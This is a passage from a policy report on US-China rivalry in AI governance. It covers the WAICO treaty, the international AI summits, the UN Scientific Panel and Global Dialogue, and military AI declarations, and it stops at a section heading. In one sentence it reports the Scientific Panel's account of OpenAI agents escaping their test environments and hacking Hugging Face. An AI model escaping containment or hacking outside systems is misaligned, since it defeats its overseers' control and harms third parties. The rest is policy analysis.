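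| 3 | Scope and functions | Civilian AI only; matching supply and demand among members; capacity building; coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards; open-source cooperation; convergence with UN work |
| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council that decides and a Secretariat; the Council elects its chair with regard to geographical balance and may create subsidiary bodies |
| 7 | Decisions | Two-thirds of members must attend; consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting |
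| 9 | Funding | Annual contributions from members, outside contributions that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, with no stated criteria; the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's notice; existing debts remain due |

The purposes in Article 2 are similar to those in almost any recent statement on AI, but Article 3 is more informative. It limits WAICO to civilian uses and gives it a role in aligning members' rules and standards, the function critics have most reason to watch. A member's clearest duty is to pay its annual contribution. None of the provisions that Magliveras describes requires a member to buy Chinese technology, refuse American technology or change a law.

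The voting rules give China no veto. Once all 38 signatories have ratified, 26 must attend for the Council to make a decision. If only 26 vote, 18 can pass a proposal. If all 38 vote, a proposal needs 26, so any 13 members, such as the 13 African signatories, can block it. These rules give members more formal power than Pax Silica gives any participant except the United States.

At first, very few members could make decisions, because three ratifications are enough to bring the agreement into force and the quorum for three members is two. Magliveras warns that a single favourable vote could then decide a matter, though only if the other member present abstained, since one vote out of two is short of two-thirds. The greater risk is that the first members would adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, which the agreement leaves to the Council.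 China is sure to be there when the Council adopts them. States that ratify later could reopen these decisions, but they would have to organise a two-thirds majority.

Funding raises a similar concern. The Council will set members' contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds the choice puzzling. It may appeal because it is a ready-made way to charge a poor country such as Lesotho far less than China. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other outside bodies if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese equipment maker could therefore pay for a training centre full of its own machines if enough members agreed that this met the conditions.

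The Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, according to SESEC. So the United States or the European Union could follow the organisation's work without joining or paying.

### Is the agreement in force?

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee's one-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026) contains no reservation exempting China from any part of the treaty.

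Three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had taken the lead in ratifying the agreement and would keep working to make the organisation operational (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement was almost certainly not in force then, since it needs two more ratifications after China's. On 15 November *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (经济日报, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, still described the organisation as being in preparation.

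Xinhua's July headline, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), was therefore premature. The delay is not unusual, as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier China-led institution, took about six months to go from signature to entry into force in 2015. Two more ratifications could come quickly, because many signatory governments face little resistance from their legislatures.

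### Who has signed

The 29 original signatories came mostly from Asia and Africa. Eight more countries signed in Beijing's next round, on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The regional grouping below follows SESEC, which counts Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
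|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
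| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

By early November Chinese officials counted 38 signatories. Guo gave that figure without naming the newest one. He called all 38 "founding members", so sources that give 29 founders and sources that give 38 may be using the term differently.

A Chinese government-linked centre cited by SESEC estimates that the first 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is on the high side, since the 37 countries have about 3.3 billion people, roughly two-fifths of the world's total. More than 40 percent of those people live in China.

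None of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD, so the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain, Israel and every large economy in the EU have not signed. Taiwan is also absent, as are Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, all three of which signed the Pax Silica declaration. China is the only signatory with companies near the frontier of AI. Malaysia packages and tests chips on a large scale, and Kazakhstan, which is in both groupings, has minerals, but no signatory has a company that can replace TSMC or ASML.

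The absence of US allies from WAICO is a change from 2015, when Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea all became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out. Relations with China have worsened since, and WAICO's programme offers rich members much less than the bank did, where their companies could hope for construction contracts. Magliveras doubts that the EU would ever join, since it has its own binding AI law, and thinks the promoters were aiming at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America all along.

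China's conference drew wider interest than its treaty. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, which opened the day after the signing. Thailand's prime minister, for example, spoke there about online fraud, but Thailand is not among the treaty's 37 signatories.

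### What members are offered

Most of the concrete promises come from the Chinese government, and countries do not have to join WAICO to benefit from them. In his speech on 17 July, according to Caixin Global's summary, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Xi also said China would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings and bring its "Mazu" weather-warning system, which uses AI, to 30 countries.

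| Offer | Who provides it | Is it tied to membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | Chinese government | No; Xi offered them to developing countries in general |
| Regional cooperation centres | Chinese government, with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC, the SCO and BRICS | No; most states in several of these blocs have not signed |
| Mazu weather warnings | Chinese government | Not in Xi's announcement |
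| Open-weight models | Chinese companies | No; anyone can download them |
| Matching of suppliers and users | WAICO | Yes, under Article 3 |
| A vote on the organisation's work | WAICO | Yes |

China's training offer of 1,000 places a year is modest once divided up. Spread over some 130 developing countries, it comes to seven or eight places each. If China gave all the places to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27. Even seven trained officials can help a small ministry, though they would not be enough to give a country an AI industry.

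The regional centres are for blocs in which few governments have signed the organisation's agreement. The signatories include only three of the Arab League's 22 members and five of the 33 in CELAC, the community of Latin American and Caribbean states. China is evidently willing to work with governments that stay outside the organisation, which makes its offer more attractive to cautious governments but also gives them less reason to join.

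Governments can already adapt China's open-weight models to local languages without joining the organization. The agreement adds a commitment to encourage a shared open-source ecosystem, which could mean help with adapting the models. Guterres praised China's open-source work at the conference and called open source essential to accessibility.

The matching platform is the most distinctive thing WAICO would do itself. A hospital system could describe the scan-reading software it needs, and the platform would connect it with a supplier in another member state. SESEC links the idea to "AI+", China's policy of putting AI into every industry. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, by Xinhua's count, so Chinese companies would probably win most of the business. This may still suit buyers in small markets, who could otherwise have trouble finding any interested vendor.

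Xi's list does not include computing power, the area where many members need help most. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for practical results such as broader access to advanced models and computing power. China has little computing power to spare because its own companies are short of advanced chips.

### What has arrived so far

WAICO has so far mainly collected signatures. On 3 November, the state planning agency said China was still trying to put the organisation into operation, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). After the eight additional countries signed, SESEC noted that the leadership and governance remained unsettled. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, but WAICO would have to be set up first.

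China's bilateral promises are in a similar state. The training places are spread over five years, so four months after Xi's speech it was too early to expect many graduates. By mid-2027, it would be fair to check whether roughly the first thousand people had been trained, where they came from and what they had learned to use.

### Capacity building at the United Nations

China had been courting the same governments at the UN before it proposed its own organisation. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with American support. "Capacity building" is the diplomatic term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in New York.

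A group of friends is an informal caucus of UN missions that share an interest. Its members can meet, compare experience and agree on what to say in a debate, but the group has no power over them. Joining commits a government to very little, so such a group is a convenient way to find out who is interested.

The UN work and WAICO share participants as well as a theme. Zambia signed the Shanghai agreement on the first day, and Caixin Global reports that the WAICO project gathered speed after China and Zambia promoted capacity building at UN headquarters. Beijing seems to have used the UN to build support for an institution outside it, but it also kept working through the UN afterwards. Guterres said in Shanghai that China was among more than 20 countries in a capacity-building network started by the UN, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

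China's case for going further rests on representation. 经济日报 argues that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that the existing system is fragmented and lags behind the technology. The first complaint is well founded, since Pax Silica's seven original signatories included no country from Africa or Latin America. The proposed remedy fits the complaint about fragmentation less well, because a new organisation outside the UN gives small foreign ministries one more forum to staff.

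### Does WAICO spread Chinese standards and dependence?

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as how to test a model's reliability or how two systems exchange data. Standards can determine which companies win a market without naming any of them. If a country's hospitals adopt a data format that Chinese products already support, a rival has to redesign its product before it can bid.

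WAICO's supporters differ in how they describe its role in technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising them first among the organization's main functions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) does not mention standards and refers instead to cooperation, governance and benefits for all humanity. Article 3 supports the RCC's description, at least on coordination.

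Article 3 lets WAICO coordinate standards but not impose them, and it does not favour Chinese ones. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles. That would be a large step for an organisation whose members joined for training and technology, and 13 reluctant members could block it in a full vote.

Chinese standards could spread even without a vote. Most members have limited technical capabilities, as SESEC points out, so few can send engineers to draft or critique specifications. Chinese experts can do both. Officials who train on Chinese tools will know those tools best when they write tenders. The matching platform could then lead them to Chinese vendors, whose systems work most easily with what is already installed. Although each step is voluntary, a country could end up with a whole stack from one supplier. SESEC sees a resemblance to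 the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether the result will be pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

The charge of dependence is still a prediction, since the organisation has hardly begun work. Lesotho and Laos will not build their own frontier models, so realistically they must choose between foreign suppliers, and having a Chinese option may help them bargain with an American one. Open-weight models further reduce the risk, because China cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's server. But China could still withhold cloud services, network equipment and updates, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

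### Openness and support for the UN

Beijing replies that any state can join. Under Article 10 any state may apply, but the Council must approve each application and has published no criteria for doing so. This is still more open than Pax Silica, to which not every state may apply. But China has had to give up little for this openness so far, because the governments most likely to contest its proposals have not applied. An application from Japan or Germany would be a better test, as would the choice of someone from outside China to run the Secretariat.

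The claim that WAICO supports the UN also has a basis in the agreement, which follows the purposes of the UN Charter and, in Article 3, calls for convergence with the UN's work on AI. Guterres lent the launch some legitimacy when he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. But his presence and praise do not put the organisation under UN authority. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a digest of Caixin's reporting, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

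WAICO might carry out what the UN agrees, or its members might settle a position in Shanghai and take it to the UN. Magliveras cites a Carnegie Endowment study that says China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions, and adds that the UN could hardly ignore the organisation if it produced real rules. WAICO's 38 signatories hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. They do not vote as a bloc today, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have independent foreign policies. But a caucus of that size, with a secretariat to prepare its papers, would be useful to China in the forums where the United States says it wants to counter Chinese influence.

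## What happens in UN bodies and AI summits that include both powers?

The United States and China accept the same AI texts more often than their speeches suggest. From November 2023 to February 2026, governments made eight main decisions on civilian AI at the international summits and in the UN General Assembly. Both powers accepted five, the United States refused two, and China refused one.

| Date | Decision | United States | China | Reason for refusing |
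|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Sponsored | Co-sponsored | |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Unclear |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity building | Joined the consensus | Sponsored | |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | Fear of excessive regulation |
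| August 2025 | UN resolution creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | Voted against | Voted in favour | UN exceeding its mandate |
| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | |

None of these decisions restricts what a government or company may do with AI, so they were easy to accept. The two governments' support for them also has not closely followed the rivalry. Washington had been restricting chip sales to China for a year when both governments signed at Bletchley, and the two American refusals came only after Trump returned to office. Yet his first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

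### The summits, from severe risk to investment

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly to discuss how the most advanced models might be misused or escape human control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed its declaration, which warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites this passage as an example of how such texts pair opportunities with risks. The signatories also agreed that many of these risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", as GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes. No later summit text signed by both powers has contained so direct a warning.

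At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign, and it is unclear why. A Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the summit.

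France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and chaired it jointly with India. Bhaumik reported in the Deccan Herald that the final statement supported AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China signed the statement, but the United States refused, arguing that excessive regulation could stifle the technology. In his speech at the summit, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

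Britain also refused. The Wire reports that the prime minister's office could not agree to every part of the text. British officials complained that it was vague about global governance and did too little on national security, whereas Washington thought it pointed towards too much regulation.

India opened the fourth summit, in February 2026, to some 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Fortune (2026) found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and put the investment boost at $200 billion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promoted American exports there. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists his offers, including a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, Peace Corps volunteers with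 technical skills, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages.

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and affordable access to AI resources. Only one theme concerns secure and trusted AI. The full text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safe".

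Eighty-eight countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration when India released it on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 91 nations. But two of the endorsers on the embassy's list are organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, which leaves 89 countries.

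The rivalry explains only part of this change of agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that each host largely sets its own programme because the series still has only an improvised secretariat. France wanted investment, and India wanted to speak for countries that fear missing out on AI. Brookings attributes the wider shift to that fear. But the new agenda also suits both powers. At a summit on access, the United States can sell its technology and China can offer training and open-weight models. A summit on severe risk instead leads other governments to ask what American and Chinese companies are building. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

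### The network of AI safety institutes

The early summits also produced a channel for technical cooperation, which China has never joined. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members develop common testing methods so that one country can understand and use another's results.

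The word "safety" has since disappeared from most of the names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The institutes' work changed less than their names. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration narrowed the work to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It cut back work on subjects such as bias and misinformation but kept areas where a failure could threaten national security. CAISI and the British institute still test models together, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Network members are therefore evaluating Chinese models without a Chinese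 institute taking part.

China established its own counterpart in early 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research bodies. Chinese scholars see exclusion from such groups as part of a pattern. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that some countries are setting the rules for AI through alliances that leave China out, which weakens the world's ability to manage its risks. The argument has some force, because a testing method works better if the developers of half the leading models accept it. But members also have reason to be cautious, because a test that shows how to make a model write malicious code is useful to attackers, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give the other such results.

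### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

At the United Nations, the two powers first took turns proposing resolutions on AI. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed without a vote, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In the passages Natorski quotes, the General Assembly said that AI could speed up development but that its "improper or malicious" design or use could pose risks.

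On 1 July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building, also without a vote. It covered training, technology transfer and help for developing countries. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which let China criticise export controls without naming them. Very similar wording later appeared in WAICO's founding agreement.

Both resolutions cover only civilian AI and make only recommendations. Each power could support the other's resolution because a government can want both safer systems and more training, and because neither resolution created a body that might later do something the other power disliked.

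### How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue began

The next UN project did create new bodies. In September 2024 an advisory group to Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy discussion that would draw on its work. Governments endorsed both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details.

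The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its job is to publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It does not conduct inspections or write rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to CSIS, it covers safe AI development, gaps in developing countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. Military uses are outside its mandate.

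The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could have forced one, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

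A month later the United States was openly hostile. On 24 September its representative told the Security Council that "so-called 'existential risks'" were among the "ideological fixations" endangering progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

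The American objection came to a recorded vote when the panel's members were appointed. More than 2,600 people had applied or been nominated. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one on 12 February 2026.

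| Vote | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Including China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| Abstaining | 2 | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| No recorded vote | 72 | |

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian work instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to.

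Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank.

America's closest partners did not adopt its position on the panel. Australia, Israel and South Korea, three of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, so belonging to that American supply-chain group evidently did not commit a government to the American view of the UN. Britain also supported the panel and asked its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China asked the members to make capacity building a "core issue".

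### What the Geneva meeting produced

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most UN member states attended, though sources give different figures. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

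They did not negotiate a declaration. The main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
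- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these points, partly because the co-chairs wrote them and nobody had to sign. Delegations disagreed more in the statements they submitted. Ayalew and colleagues found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, or in that of the Chinese-backed Group of Friends on capacity building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Japan, an American partner, did not, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the division was not simply between American partners and Chinese ones.

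Access to AI technology came up more often than any other subject. Ayalew and colleagues think it is the only subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development.

The Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report that its members had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The members warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that they also found more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies.

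To address this clutter, the meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without placing a regulator above them. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, under which governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can read. Chatham House considers this useful for countries outside the rivalry but accepts that it could not bind the United States or China. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

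Severe risk returned to the UN agenda on 23 September, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Shortly before the meeting, the Scientific Panel had described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that the two powers nevertheless took opposite positions. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

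Still, Kratsios took part. The United States risks little by discussing AI in the Security Council, where it has a veto, unlike in the General Assembly, where it has only one vote among 193. The administration has also left some room for cooperation. In June Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said Washington was discussing joint responses to cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure but had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

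### How the rivalry changes a forum

A host who wants both powers to sign can weaken the text until neither has a reason to refuse. The New Delhi summit is the best-documented case. The Paris statement had called for "safe" and "ethical" AI. A year later, the New Delhi declaration omitted both words and referred instead to "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", which MeriTalk notes is close to the Trump administration's position. The United States signed, although Kratsios had told the summit a day before the declaration was released that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

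India had settled on this wording before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, circulated to member states in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. India said it delayed the release by a day to seek more signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The draft does not show whether American officials had asked for the softer language or Indian officials had anticipated their objections.

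Opinions differ on whether the American signature was worth what was given up for it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American endorsement as a sign that AI companies approved. Brookings sees the endorsement as showing some openness to voluntary cooperation. Both readings are plausible. But nine days earlier the United States had voted against a scientific panel with no regulatory powers, which suggests that it objects more to permanent institutions than to shared statements.

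Refusing to sign has a less obvious effect on later summits. The United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 Paris statement, which went ahead with the support of 61 others. But India, the next host, could see from the refusal what Washington would not accept. If India wrote its text with Paris in mind, the refusal shaped the summit series more than an American signature would have.

Governments can also turn to a forum more favourable to them. On 6 July 2026, at the Geneva Dialogue, China's ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. He also invited delegates to China's conference in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Ten days later, 29 governments signed the agreement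 in Shanghai for WAICO, an organisation China had proposed. China was the host in Shanghai, after being one of more than 160 delegations in Geneva.

The United States made a similar choice. It held its own summit in Washington, which ended ten days before the Geneva meeting opened, and 35 governments there signed a statement favouring light regulation. That statement would have had little chance of passing in the General Assembly.

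A government can move to another venue without abandoning the first. China remains active at the UN, and many governments attended more than one of that summer's meetings. But the shared forum loses some of its purpose, because governments go elsewhere to settle the offers that matter most to them.

### Does American withdrawal hand influence to China?

Many analysts warn that China gains influence in international bodies when the United States steps back from them. CSIS sees a "leadership vacuum" at the UN that China appears ready to fill. Werbach also expects China's influence in international organisations to grow, but adds that the organisations may lose influence, which would make China's gains less significant.

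The Geneva results give the first claim limited support. Two of the co-chairs' four points are about capacity and unequal access, which China has made its main themes. But developing countries would have raised these subjects without China, and Kratsios himself told the New Delhi summit that poorer countries were falling behind. The co-chairs also included human rights, which the Group of 77 and China had left out of their statement. And they called the UN a "convening platform", a smaller role than the "main channel" Jia had asked for.

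There is better evidence that the Dialogue matters less without American support. The United States has most of the leading developers and the chips they need, and no agreement reached in Geneva can oblige it to share or restrain either. CSIS concludes that American rejection greatly reduces the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. But American participation had not produced binding rules either. The Bletchley Declaration and both 2024 resolutions, which Washington supported, were voluntary. American withdrawal has therefore reduced the support and attention these forums receive, but they already had little authority.

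China's gains look most solid in technical standards. In March 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products depend. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work to turn it into a testing system, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Chinese experts also run a new ITU group on AI in robots and other machines.

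ITU standards are voluntary, as summit declarations are, but unlike the declarations they can provide recognised tests, which a ministry without its own laboratory may require bidders to pass.

Even here, American withdrawal is only part of the explanation. China was investing in standards work well before Trump returned to office, with what CSIS calls mixed results. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American chip company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised. China also works with foreign partners. Huawei and China Mobile share one new project, on verifying the identity of AI agents, with the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments. American companies could join such groups even if their government doesn't change its mind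 about the UN, though it would help if Washington treated joining as a way to carry out its own instruction to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

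## How does the rivalry affect rules for military AI?

WAICO and the UN's Geneva Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. For military uses, governments rely on separate declarations, UN votes and treaty talks. The United States and China both endorsed a statement on responsible military AI in February 2023, but three years later neither endorsed the latest text from the same series of summits.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China |
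|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised in November | 58 states by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 states | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
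| UN resolution on military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against | Did not oppose |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Decision on further autonomous-weapons talks | 21 November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |

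### Why military AI is so hard to regulate

Armies keep their AI secret because revealing how their targeting software recognises a tank, for example, would also show the enemy how to disguise one. Each side therefore has to guess at the other's capabilities, and cautious planners tend to overestimate them.

Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they could not easily tell whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. A drone that waits may look exactly like one that does not, and the difference may be a single software setting. An army could also show inspectors one version of the software and install another after they leave. Even full access to the software would leave doubts. A modern image-recognition system uses millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, so inspectors would have to test it, and tests cover only the situations that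 someone thought to try. The army would probably refuse such access anyway, because it would expose the system's weaknesses.

Governments could agree to record who approved each strike, so that investigators could check afterwards. But the state under suspicion would hold the records, and investigators would need a way to tell whether it had altered them. None of the texts in the table provides for inspections.

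Both powers also fear that restraint will slow them down. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links so heavily that a drone that must wait for an operator's permission can be useless. Drone makers have responded by adding software that steers the last stretch of a flight without an operator.

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. Six months earlier, Washington had published principles for using such systems responsibly. Replicator is compatible with those principles because they do not limit how many autonomous weapons a country may build.

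### The American declaration of 2023

The State Department released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised version that November. Its ten non-binding measures concern how armed forces manage their own systems, and ask governments to:

- adopt the principles in their armed forces and review whether their military AI complies with international law;
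- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons;
- reduce unintended bias and take care in developing and using the systems;
- let their own defence staff audit the methods, data and design;
- train the people who use the systems or approve their use;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

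The declaration prohibits no weapon and does not require a person to approve each strike. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text omits this. Its audits are internal, so they do not reassure a rival.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not. In a 2021 position paper, China had urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It had little reason to endorse measures written by its main rival, although most of the ten would suit any competent army, since weapons that fail unexpectedly endanger the troops who use them. China could follow nearly all of the measures without endorsing the declaration, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did.

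### Three REAIM summits

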